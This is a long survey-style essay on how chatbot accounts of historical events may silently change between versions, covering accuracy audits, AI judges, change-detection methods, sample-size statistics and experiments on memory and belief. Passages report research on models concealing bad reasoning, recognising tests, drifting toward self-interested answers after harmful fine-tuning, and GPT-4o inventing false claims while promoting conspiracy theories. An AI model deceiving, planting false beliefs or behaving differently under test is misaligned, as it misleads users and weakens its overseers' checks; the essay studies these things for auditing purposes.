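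Even the best combination of chatbot and language gave a fully accurate answer only about half the time. Bard in Russian and Bing Chat in Ukrainian managed about 30% or less. The researchers looked for several kinds of failure:

- **Wrong or partly wrong answers.** Researchers have established that the Nazis killed about 33,000 Jews at Babyn Yar, a ravine in Kyiv, in September 1941. ChatGPT gave a range of 30,000 to 60,000, which the coders counted as partly accurate.

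- **No useful answer.** Sometimes a safeguard blocked the question. Bing Chat also gave irrelevant replies in Ukrainian, especially to questions with unusual historical terms.

- **Invented details.** More than half of Bard's answers included false claims that went beyond the question, such as wrong dates or testimony from witnesses who never existed. In one answer, the Germans arrested the nationalist leader Stepan Bandera in 1941 for refusing to fight the Soviet Union.

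- **Inconsistent moral comments.** More than half of ChatGPT's answers in English and Russian included moral language, such as calling an event a "dark chapter". All its English answers about atrocities against Ukrainians did so, but only about half of its answers on the Holocaust in general.

Models are not wrong to call a massacre horrific, but they do so unevenly, and a reader might conclude that the killings described without such a comment were less serious.

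The chatbots did best on general questions about the Holocaust, where about 70% of Bard's and ChatGPT's English answers were accurate. They did worse on lesser-known massacres and worst on atrocities against Ukrainians, where ChatGPT gave no fully accurate answers in Ukrainian. The study came out in 2026, but the researchers collected the answers in September 2023 and asked each question only once. The results are therefore weak evidence about current chatbots, though later work has also found a contrast between famous and obscure events.

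In November 2024, Ulloa and colleagues put yes-or-no questions about four atrocities to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models got 37 of 370 answers wrong. Eighteen of these errors were among the 55 answers in Khmer about the Cambodian genocide, a rate of 33%, compared with 6% for all other answers. Several answers about Cambodia blamed Vietnam for the genocide or described the Khmer Rouge leaders as patriots. Mixtral, a French model, could hardly handle Khmer and answered one question with "Angkor Wat".

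Some of the errors are debatable. One question asked whether the estimate of 80,000 deaths at the Majdanek camp was exaggerated. Gemini replied in German that it was slightly too high, citing a historian's 2005 figure of 78,000. The team marked this as wrong because the expected answer was no. In another case, Gemini answered a yes-or-no question about Ukraine incorrectly but gave the right explanation.

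The answer key also has at least one mistake. It gives "no" as the answer to whether the Khmer Rouge committed genocide against the Vietnamese in Cambodia, although the paper notes that the international tribunal found that they did. A model that answered in line with the ruling would be marked wrong.

In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight leading models the Polish school-leaving exams in history from 2023 to 2025. The models scored close to full marks, but they did consistently worse on Polish history than on world history. They also sometimes took a historical source at face value when the task was to examine it critically. That weakness could matter for contested events, because many of the available sources are partisan.

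### How far to trust an AI judge

Reading tens of thousands of answers by hand would take too long, so most large audits use AI judges. How well this works depends on what the judge has to decide.

Guey and colleagues used two AI annotators, and neither coded answers from its own model. They agreed 98.4% of the time on whether an answer named a particular claimant, but only 79.1% of the time on whether it treated the credit as fully contested, partly contested or settled. For HistoricalMisinfo, agreement on whether an answer was factual was 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was only about 0.35 on the finer classification that separates sanitization from false balance, so the shares of each kind of failure are less certain than the overall rates.

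The results also depended heavily on the choice of judge. Two judges scoring the same neutral answers from GPT-4.1-mini classed 8.3% and 28.2% of them as non-factual. All three judges ranked Mistral's model last and Grok-3-mini first or close to first, so the ranking is more reliable than any single percentage.

HistoricalMisinfo checked its AI judges against five people, who rated 30 answers. The judges' majority matched the human majority better (0.72) than the people matched one another (0.56), and the paper concluded that AI judges were a reliable substitute for human raters. This comparison favours the judges, because a majority vote evens out individual mistakes. The sample was also small, and none of the raters was a professional historian.

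Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If each judge is right with probability q and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three is right with probability

q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

If three models are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if all three make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Models may well share mistakes, since developers train them on much of the same text. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) warns for this reason that agreement between models is evidence of consistency, not accuracy.

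*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of legal texts, found that three AI judges agreed with one another about how comprehensive an answer was far more than three human annotators did (0.41 compared with 0.09). Yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (between 0.16 and 0.33). An audit of omissions needs to measure something close to comprehensiveness, so the result gives historians reason to be cautious about AI judges too, though the low agreement among the humans makes their scores an unreliable standard.

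For *Selective Reception* (2026), a study of how later commentators read the medieval rabbi Nachmanides, two scholars judged the same set of textual relations and agreed only weakly. Where they agreed, Claude Opus 4.6 matched them moderately well, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which produced all the study's reported scores, hardly matched them at all. The study therefore uses the scores only to compare systems with one another.

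A model used as a judge can also favor one account of a disputed event. Jahrmann and colleagues used Grok to check the historical accuracy of one of their games about Moritz Schlick's murder. ChatGPT's narration of the game had stressed the influence of right-wing ideology on the killer. Grok's review disputed this, describing the motives as "personal and psychological, not directly political". If a researcher had used Grok to score the game without a reference narrative, ChatGPT would have lost marks because its interpretation differed from Grok's.

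AI judges seem good enough to check whether an answer includes a specific fact, but much less reliable at grading its tone or balance. This is a good reason to use checklists where possible and to have historians read a sample of the lowest-scoring answers.

### Audits from different years

Arranged by date, these audits seem to show rapid progress. In 2023, three chatbots accurately answered at most half of the questions about wartime Ukraine. In late 2024, five models answered 88 of 90 questions about the Holodomor correctly. By 2026, leading models were scoring nearly full marks on Polish history exams.

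Models have very probably improved, but the audits can't show by how much, because they used different questions and scoring methods. Yes-or-no questions, for instance, are easier than open ones, since guessing is right half the time. The average score can also rise even if models stop mentioning a particular fact.

These audits show slant and omission, but none of them establishes historical drift by itself. They do make drift easier to test for, because HistoricalMisinfo, the Ukraine audit and the study of four atrocities all publish their questions and expected answers, which other researchers can use to test the next version of a model.

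## How to detect a change between model versions

If an auditor puts the same questions to an old and a new version of a model, some answers will differ, but some would also differ if the auditor asked the old version twice. Detecting historical drift therefore means testing separately whether the model has changed and whether its account of history has changed. Researchers have inexpensive, sensitive methods for the first test and a sound method for the second, but nobody seems to have applied the second method to history yet.

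Whether a model has changed and whether its account of the past has changed are separate questions. Moving a model to different computer chips can slightly alter its output without changing any fact it gives about the past. If the company instead rewrites only the system prompt, the chatbot's account of a massacre may change that day, even though the model is the same.

### Has the model changed?

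The methods for the first question mostly use an API, a connection through which programs send prompts to a model. One approach is a two-sample test, which compares two collections of output. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, had models continue 25 short extracts from Wikipedia, about ten times each. For every pair of continuations of the same extract, their software counts the positions at which both have the same token. If S<sub>old</sub> is the average count for two old continuations, S<sub>new</sub> the average for two new ones, and S<sub>mixed</sub> the average for one of each, the distance between the samples is

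D = S<sub>old</sub> + S<sub>new</sub> − 2·S<sub>mixed</sub>

Suppose two continuations from the same sample match at 12 of 50 positions on average, but an old continuation and a new one match at only 9. Then D is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9, or 6. To check whether that could be due to chance, the software can repeatedly shuffle all the continuations into two random groups and recompute D each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D of 6 or more, the model has probably changed.

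In simulations, the test typically detected an altered model 77% of the time. The alterations included quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save money. The test could also detect fine-tuning on computer code, although the prompts had nothing to do with code. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models differed from the originals. Each check cost less than a dollar.

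*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test hardly ever detected quantization of smaller models in its experiments. The test could also raise false alarms, because two services running the same model with different software can produce noticeably different text.

Log-probability tracking is far more sensitive. Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply, and records up to 20 of these log probabilities. They fluctuate with server load, so the method averages them over many requests and tests whether the averages have shifted. Even a meaningless prompt can reveal fine-tuning, because fine-tuning usually alters parameters throughout a model. The method detected fine-tuning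 on a single example, but only 23% of the services the researchers could reach returned log probabilities.

Researchers monitored 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, all but three of them in models whose parameters anyone can download. They asked some of the providers what had happened. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The researchers found no changes in the 19 OpenAI services they monitored.

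*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), that needs only the text of the output. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, to zero, so the model should always pick the most probable token. For some prompts, called border inputs, the top two tokens are almost equally probable, and tiny numerical differences between runs decide which one appears. Even a slight change to the model's parameters tends to make one clearly more probable, so the other stops appearing.

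The software finds border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one first token. It samples five of them 50 times each as a reference, and later checks need only three samples of each. The researchers monitored 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in provider Together AI's public changelog, which showed that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

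| Method | Access needed | Cost of hourly checks for a year | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test on outputs | Text of the output | $146 | 0.67 |
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities, which 23% of services return | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| B3IT | First token of the output, and border inputs, which exist for 78% of services | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The costs are based on the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. A detection score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 is perfect. The last two scores come from different sets of models, so the small gap between them means little.

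These methods can't identify what changed. They could detect a difference because the model runs on a new chip or because its account of a famine was rewritten. They are most useful for deciding when to run a full set of history questions, since an auditor can use them to check a model every hour for a few dollars a year. Auditors should also ask the history questions on a fixed schedule, because an API check won't catch a change to a chatbot's own system prompt, such as the one that made Grok bring up South Africa.

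### Studies that repeated their questions

In the best-known early comparison, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found large changes on several tasks, some for the better and some for the worse. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that they also measured how often the same version gave a different answer when asked again, which was 2.8% of the time for one model and 7.0% for the other. Their study showed that a model's answers can change substantially within a few months, though it did not examine accounts of the past.

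For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put over 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. They separated questions whose answers should change with events, such as who would win, from questions whose answers should stay the same. The stable group included questions that touch on recent history, with 12 about the candidates' upbringing, careers, platforms and voting records before 2024, and 17 about earlier debates on issues such as healthcare.

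The researchers turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how far each day's answer was from the average over the whole period. In models without web access, they found sudden, lasting changes on three dates. The change in GPT-4o on 2 October coincided with OpenAI replacing the May version with the August version. The changes on 3 and 24 September have no known cause. The 3 September change appeared in models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, which is odd because the companies are competitors and the researchers had requested fixed snapshots of some of the Anthropic models. The researchers also switched to a different Perplexity model that day, so a change in their own software may be the cause.

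A sudden change in this measure doesn't necessarily mean that a factual claim changed. After 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet began an answer about the popular vote with an apology, but still declined to make a prediction in much the same way as before. The analysis doesn't show whether any fact about a candidate's past appeared in or disappeared from the answers. Cen and colleagues have released all the answers, so historians could still check. The project cost about $33,500, plus $11,300 in free credits from OpenAI and Google, so collecting the data again would be expensive.

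*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) is the repeated study closest to history. Twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot set-ups, through ordinary chat windows, to judge 40 actions of US presidents since Barack Obama. The chatbots scored each action from −5 to +5 for its long-term effect on the country and added a short comment. The scores were fairly stable. For most set-ups, scores given 25 days apart differed less from each other than from the scores of another company's chatbot.

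But Vasilyev also found three changes in the services themselves:

- Mistral moved the account to a new interface. Its scores became milder, its confidence fell by about a point on a five-point scale, and its comments became about three times as long.
- On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave August 2026 as the end of its training data, where it usually gave January. On those days it wrote longer comments and scored actions at zero about twice as often.
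- On five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, the older Opus 5 became markedly more neutral. At one of its two settings, the share of zero scores rose from 0.3% to 8%, and words such as "uncertain" and "contested" appeared in twice as many comments. Its usual answers returned on the day of the release.

The Opus 5 episode fits the definition of silent historical drift. Judgments of past events changed for a few days, no new evidence about those events explains the change, and nothing in the interface revealed it. Vasilyev chose this five-day period after seeing the data, which makes a chance pattern more likely, but a comparison of all the days before the release with all the days after it still showed a difference. The study measured how important and beneficial the chatbots judged events to be, not whether they stated the facts correctly.

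Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, compared two releases of Grok on abortion. This isn't a question about history, but the result matters for anyone designing a historical test. Simulated users revealed their political views and then asked whether abortion should be legal. On a scale from 0 (never) to 10 (always), with refusals counted as 5, the average answer changed little, from 5.10 for Grok 3 to 4.72 for Grok 4.3. But when Grok 3 took a position, it leaned towards the user's own views, whether the user was liberal or conservative. Grok 4.3 still did this for conservatives but no longer for liberals.

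An average across users can hide a change that affects only some of them. A model might keep its usual account of a famine for most people and soften it for those who sound sceptical. To catch this, an auditor would have to vary what the user reveals about themselves, and report refusals separately from neutral answers.

### Calibrating the measurement

In a study from October 2026, Kaplan describes how to tell a real change from noise. The study is about what Kaplan calls a model's disposition, such as whether it refuses harmful requests or accepts being shut down, but most of the method would work just as well for a model's accounts of the past.

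The first part is a null test, which compares a model with itself, so the true difference is zero. Kaplan put every question to the same unchanged model twice and compared the two sets of answers. Across 40 model set-ups, the 95% interval around the measured difference in self-interested behaviour excluded zero in two cases, the number expected by chance. A null test has to include every source of variation in the real comparison. Kaplan found that readings of one unmodified model varied by up to 3 points between servers, so taking both samples in the same hour on the same machine would make the measurement look more precise than it is.

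Second, Kaplan compared each answer from one version with the other version's answer to the same question, which removes the effect of some questions being harder than others. Kaplan also wrote each question in six wordings but counted them as one question in the statistics. Six ways of asking about Jedwabne provide less information than questions about six different massacres, so an auditor who counted them separately would be too confident in the result.

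The third part is to run the test on models that have been deliberately changed by a known amount. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Because each share was known, the results show how large it must be before the test detects anything. Someone studying history could do the same with accounts of massacres, varying the share that leaves out the perpetrators.

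When the test finds no drift, Kaplan states how much drift it could have missed. A result of "no change" might mean that any change is probably smaller than 3 points, or that the test was too small to detect a change of 10. With 30 questions, Kaplan could detect changes of about 3 points where a model nearly always gave the same kind of answer, and of about 6.5 to 11 points where its answers varied more. Most of the noise came from the models' randomness and little from the AI judge, so adding questions improves precision more than using a better judge would.

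Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users or companies can often switch this off. The experiments also produced an unexpected result for one such model, Qwen3.5-9B. The table shows how far it moved towards self-interested answers after harmful training, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off |
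|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 50% | 0.9 points | 15.0 points |
| 75% | 1.2 points | 30.4 points |
| 90% | 8.7 points | 36.1 points |
| 100% | 12.1 points | 42.9 points |

An auditor who tested the 75% version only with reasoning turned on would have concluded that it was unchanged. In another experiment on this version, 256 tokens of reasoning, a few sentences, cut the measured shift from 21 points to 5. The model reasoned its way to a bad answer and then concealed it in under 2% of replies, so concealment does not explain the drop. Kaplan suggests that the training may mainly have changed how the model answers directly, because the training examples contained no reasoning. Another possibility Kaplan raises is that reasoning lets the developer's earlier safety training take effect again.

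Kaplan did not test historical questions, commercial models or real updates, so we don't know whether reasoning would restore a fact that fine-tuning had pushed out of a model's direct answers. Reasoning might also lead a model to leave a fact out, since DeepSeek-R1 sometimes mentioned a censored topic in its reasoning but not in its answer. Companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, so a historical audit should test a model with and without it.

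### A worked example with 200 events

As an illustration, suppose an auditor chooses 200 events and one core fact about each, such as who carried out a massacre. The auditor asks each version about every event ten times and records how often the fact appears. The relevant fact appears in 80% of the old version's answers and 74% of the new version's.

The change differs from event to event. If these differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, which is roughly what chance alone would produce with ten answers per version, the standard error of the average change is

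SE = 20 / √200 = 1.4 points

The 95% interval for the fall is about 3.2 to 8.8 points. It excludes zero, so the new version very probably mentions core facts less often.

The smallest change the auditor would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors, or about 4 points. (The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection.) To detect a change of 2 points, the auditor would need 800 events. If the average had fallen by only 1 point, the auditor should conclude that any change is probably smaller than about 3.3 points in either direction, not that nothing changed.

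Suppose that 199 accounts stay the same and mentions of the core fact about one massacre fall from 90% to 60%. The average over all 200 events falls by 0.15 points, far too little to notice. Even if the fact vanished, the average would fall by less than half a point. Kaplan had a milder version of this problem in a preliminary run, where a combined score for seven kinds of behaviour stayed within the noise although one of them had worsened by about 18 points.

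The auditor therefore has to test each event separately, but 200 tests at the 5% level would produce about ten false alarms even if nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction, which Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, use to compare many features of generated text, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here it falls from 0.05 to 0.00025. If p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the old and new rates of mention, the number of answers needed from each version is about

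n = (3.66 + 0.84)² · [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

where 3.66 replaces the usual 1.96 because of the stricter threshold. For a fall from 90% to 60%, n is 20.25 × 0.33 / 0.09, or about 75.

| What the auditor wants to detect | Answers per event from each version | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| An average fall of 4 points over 200 events | 10 | 4,000 |
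| A fall from 90% to 60% for any one of 200 events | 75 | 30,000 |
| The same fall for one event chosen in advance | 29 | 58 |

Broad drift is thus much easier to detect than the silencing of a single event, unless someone already suspects which event it will be. A smaller loss, such as a fall from 90% to 80% for any one of the 200 events, is even harder to detect, and the auditor would need about 500 answers about each event from each version.

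Historians could reduce the work by naming a few events of special concern before the new version comes out. An auditor could also screen all 200 events with ten answers each, then collect new answers about the ten most suspicious. Because the second round involves only ten tests, about 50 answers per event from each version would be enough. But the screening might miss the affected event, and the second round is possible only while the old version is still available.

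### What can spoil the comparison

Companies often withdraw old versions. Nobody can query Grok 3 any longer, and Timoneda could compare it with Grok 4.3 only because he had saved its conversations from February 2026. Saved answers are enough to repeat an old question, but not to ask the old version a new one. If people begin to suspect in 2027 that a chatbot has stopped mentioning a particular massacre, and no one asked about it in 2026, there will be nothing to compare. This is a reason to cover many events from the start, including obscure ones. (Whether companies should have to keep old versions is a question about responsibility.)

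Web search can also change the answers of an unchanged model. When Cen and colleagues gave GPT-4o access to search, they saw step changes in its answers that did not appear without search. They also found that a limit on answer length had cut off many of the answers written with search, making them look more alike than they were. An auditor should ask each question with search on and off where possible, and save the pages the chatbot retrieves.

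AI judges change too. Two judges in the HistoricalMisinfo study gave rates about 20 points apart for the same answers, so an auditor who switched from one to the other between tests could report a shift that never happened. An auditor can avoid this by saving all the answers and having one judge score the old and new ones together. Kaplan argues that the judge doesn't have to be perfect, because a constant bias affects both versions and cancels out. This doesn't help if the judge can't detect any of the change. For example, the HistoricalMisinfo judges would miss it if a new version began to inflate death tolls.

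Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Kaplan's AI judges rated the study's questions 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test. That didn't appear to affect the results, since the questions that looked most like tests showed no more or less drift than the others. But this is little reassurance about a model that a developer has trained to do well on known tests. Questions in real users' words, mixed with questions on other topics, would be harder to recognize as a test.

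Test questions can also leak into training data. Dima and colleagues consider it likely that many models have trained on common benchmarks. The historical audits that published their questions and expected answers made it possible for the next model to learn them. A rise in the score might mean only that the model has memorized the test. An auditor can check for this by keeping a second set of questions private. If scores rise on the published set but not on the private one, a leak is the likely explanation.

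### Tracing a shift to its cause

After finding a shift, the auditor should first check whether new evidence or scholarship justifies it. If not, the auditor can try to find the stage at which the account changed. Some comparisons are possible from outside the company.

| Comparison | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Ask both versions with web search off | If the shift disappears, the retrieved pages probably caused it |
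| Ask the same versions through the API, without the chatbot's system prompt | If the shift disappears, the cause is probably the prompt or another part of the chatbot |
| Ask the new version for details that only a model that knows the fact could give | If the details are right, the model still has the information, so lost training data is a less likely cause |
| For open models, compare the versions before fine-tuning | If they already differ, the cause is probably in the corpus or the pretraining |

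The third comparison needs careful wording. If the auditor asks "Didn't the army carry out the massacre?", a model may simply agree. Asking for the commander's name or the date of the trial is better. A wrong answer doesn't prove that a filter removed the documents, because fine-tuning can also make a fact hard to reach.

A shift that appears within hours and then vanishes suggests a change to the system prompt or a server, since training takes longer. Published prompts and changelogs can support an explanation, but Vasilyev found only one published version of Opus 5's prompt, dated July, and it could not explain the change in September.

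The strongest evidence would come from an experiment by the developer. Kaplan advises organizations that fine-tune a model to do it twice, once with the material they are unsure about and once without it, and to keep everything else the same. If only one model no longer states the fact, the material is the cause. A company could test a new filter this way, though repeating the pretraining of a large model would be very expensive.

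Access to a model's internal workings can reveal that training has changed the model, but may not by itself show that the change is harmful. Kaplan measured internal activity along directions that other researchers have linked to traits such as power-seeking. Fine-tuning Qwen on correct medical advice produced a shift in this measurement about twice as large as the additional shift from harmful advice, although the model's behaviour did not become more self-interested.

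### The record an auditor should keep

An auditor's saved answers play the part of the uncut encyclopedia volume, the older text with which someone can later compare the new one. To be useful, the record should include:

- **The questions:** their exact wording, language and order, and anything that the simulated user revealed beforehand.
- **The system:** the product, the model name requested and the version label actually served, with the date and time.
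- **The settings:** the system prompt if known, the temperature, the length limit, whether reasoning was on and for how long, and whether web search was on.
- **The answers:** every answer in full, including refusals and failed attempts, with any pages that the chatbot retrieved.
- **The standard:** the checklist or reference narrative, its sources, and the date up to which it reflects the scholarship.
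- **The scoring:** the judge's version and instructions, and a sample that historians scored by hand.
- **The precision:** the null test, the smallest change that the test could detect, and the bounds on any finding of no change.
- **The auditor's own changes:** updates to the software that sent the questions, which might have explained the steps of September 2024.

Someone who uses only a chat window usually can't record the exact model version or the full prompt. Vasilyev partly got around this by asking the Claude models every day when their training data ended. The dates models give are unreliable, but a sudden change in them was the only visible sign that the service behind Claude Sonnet 5 had changed.

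## Whether changed answers change what people remember and record

A change in a model's account of the past affects collective memory only if people believe and repeat the new account, or if it enters the sources from which other people and later models learn. Proof that a model has stopped mentioning a massacre would therefore not show that collective memory has changed. Researchers have tested the effect on people in experiments lasting from minutes to about two months, but they have measured only parts of the effect on the written record.

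### What people learn from an AI summary

Two experiments closely resemble how people use chatbots to learn about history. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 193 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 in either a ChatGPT summary or a blog post by experts. A second experiment, with about 1,900 people, added the 1968 student protests that led to Ethnic Studies departments at American universities, and used Wikipedia as the human-written text.

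In both experiments, readers of the AI summaries answered more factual questions correctly. The difference was 0.48 standard deviations, so a random reader of the AI summary would outscore a random reader of the other text roughly 63% of the time. Telling people that AI had written the text made no significant difference. Readers also learned the facts better from politically slanted AI summaries than from Wikipedia. The first experiment favoured ChatGPT, because the researchers had given it the test questions and answers before it wrote. In the second, they chose questions that readers could answer from any of the texts.

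*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) measured opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, apparently among the same readers. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of GPT-4o's ordinary summaries averaged 3.57, though those summaries were accurate and nobody had asked for a slant. Readers of deliberately liberal summaries averaged 3.67, and readers of deliberately conservative ones averaged 3.36. The conservative slant mainly moved readers who were already conservative.

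The ordinary summaries had a small effect on readers' opinions (0.14 standard deviations). In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell suggests that the effect could compound if people often ask chatbots for facts, but the experiment can't show this because participants gave their opinions right after reading. It also compared a chatbot with Wikipedia, not two versions of a chatbot. It seems plausible that a new version that framed strikes differently would cause a similar shift among its readers, but nobody appears to have tested this.

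### Planting false memories

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested how people's memories change when a chatbot reinforces something false. They showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery, then asked three of the four groups 25 questions, five of them misleading. One question mentioned the robbers' car, although the robbers had come on foot. The researchers told the generative chatbot to agree with people's answers and elaborate on them. The table gives the share of the five false details that people later remembered as real.

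| How people received the misleading questions | Right afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The false memories from the generative chatbot did not fade within the week. But the gap between the chatbot group and the first group, which had seen no misleading questions, shrank from 26 to 16 points because people in the first group also began to misremember the video.

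In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article, and found that a misleading chatbot caused more false recollection than a misleading summary. Conversation may therefore be more likely than reading to create false memories. But both experiments used chatbots that researchers had set up to mislead, and both tested memories of a video or article that people had just seen. The results may not apply to a chatbot's account of 1791, which no one alive remembers.

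### Strengthening and correcting false beliefs

Beliefs about events that people did not witness are closer to collective memory. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, in the three experiments that used GPT-4o.

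| Version of GPT-4o | When it argued for the theory | When it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, with an instruction to argue truthfully | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

When the model was free to lie, it could strengthen a belief about as much as it could weaken one. Adding a sentence or so to the system prompt removed roughly two-thirds of the misleading effect. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

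The false beliefs were also easy to correct. In the first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims lowered belief to about 6 points below where it had started. But this correction came in the same session, and participants learned that the AI had misled them, whereas people get no such notice when a chatbot's account of the past silently changes.

Chatbots can also correct beliefs that people already hold, including some about history. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 US adults who believed at least one of six such theories, including that the historical evidence for the Holocaust is unreliable. A short conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered belief by 13 points more than a conversation about working from home did, and the pattern was the same for each theory. Among the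 896 people who came back five to six weeks later, an estimated 49% of the effect remained.

In an earlier study in *Science*, which MIT Sloan describes, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that a similar effect lasted at least two months. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on political opinions with 76,977 people in the UK. In the experiment with a follow-up, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

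The longest follow-up in any of these experiments was two months, while collective memory forms over years and generations. Even the advantage in learning facts may not last. PsyPost's *ChatGPT acts as a “cognitive crutch” that weakens memory, new research suggests* describes an experiment in which students who relied on AI to study tended to remember less of the material weeks later. No long-term study has followed people who learn history from chatbots, or compared what a group remembered before and after a model's account changed. Jahrmann and colleagues, who wrote about models and collective memory, explicitly set this question aside.

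### Why omissions are hard to test

Researchers who ran the experiments on false memories and beliefs could ask people about something specific that the AI had told them. They have less to ask about when the AI omits something. Karell and colleagues, for example, tested only facts that appeared in all the texts, so their results can't show what readers missed when a text left something out. Asking about a fact that only one text contained would prove little, because people who read a text without it would obviously do worse.

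A more useful study would test whether the omission changes how people judge the event. Researchers could give one group a full account of a famine and another a sanitized one, then ask both weeks later who was responsible. They could also show everyone the missing fact and see who rejects it. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment with a chatbot.

Outside an experiment, a reader has to know the subject already to notice that something is wrong. For example, when Waddington asked ChatGPT about the children's book *Der Giftpilz*, it gave a correct lead to Goebbels's diary but later denied it. It also named Julius Streicher as the author, but Streicher was the publisher and Ernst Hiemer wrote the book. Finally, it linked to a "scholarly resource" that turned out to be a neo-Nazi edition of the book, with a tribute to Streicher as a martyr.

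Waddington received three bad answers and one good lead, all in the same confident tone, and could tell them apart only by already knowing the material. Waddington concludes that "the failures are visible only to the people who least need the tool".

The historian Jan Burzlaff also found an omission because he knew the original. According to Scimex's *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust*, he had ChatGPT summarize the testimony of Luisa D., who was seven during the Holocaust. The summary left out that her mother had cut her own finger to give her dying child drops of blood.

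Omissions might even make people forget facts they once knew. *Forgetting the unforgettable through conversation* reports experiments on memories of the attacks of 11 September 2001. When a speaker recounts shared memories selectively, both speaker and listener forget more of the unmentioned details that are related to what was said than of those that are unrelated. If chatbots have this effect, an answer that describes a massacre without mentioning its perpetrators could weaken a reader's memory of who they were. But the effect may not occur with chatbots, because *Socially-Shared Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in the Presence of Others* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) found that listeners forgot in this way only when other people were really present.

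### From an answer to the next corpus

An answer can enter the written record even if it persuades nobody. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a paragraph about a local massacre and publishes the answer on a tourist website. A crawler copies the page, a developer trains the next model on it, and that model becomes more likely to give the same account. The next person who writes about the town may find that the page and the chatbot agree and mistake them for independent sources.

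Writing with a model can also change the writer's mind. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, and it shifted both what they wrote and what they thought afterwards. Costello and colleagues, who had participants write mock social media posts, found that conversations debunking a conspiracy theory had a large positive effect on the posts, while those promoting one had little effect.

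In August 2026, about 24% of the web pages that crawlers can reach contained text that AI had written or edited, according to an estimate by Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages and corrected for the detectors' errors. The share was 32.8% in English and 17.0% in other languages. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from fewer than 5 a year in the two years before.

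The share was 11.6% on the sites at the centre of the web's network of links, such as the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on those at its edge, which belong mostly to small businesses, local organizations and individuals. Government and university sites had less AI text than commercial ones. Accounts of well-documented events are therefore less exposed to AI text, because large institutions cover them. The history of a village is more likely to be on a small site, with few other pages to check it against.

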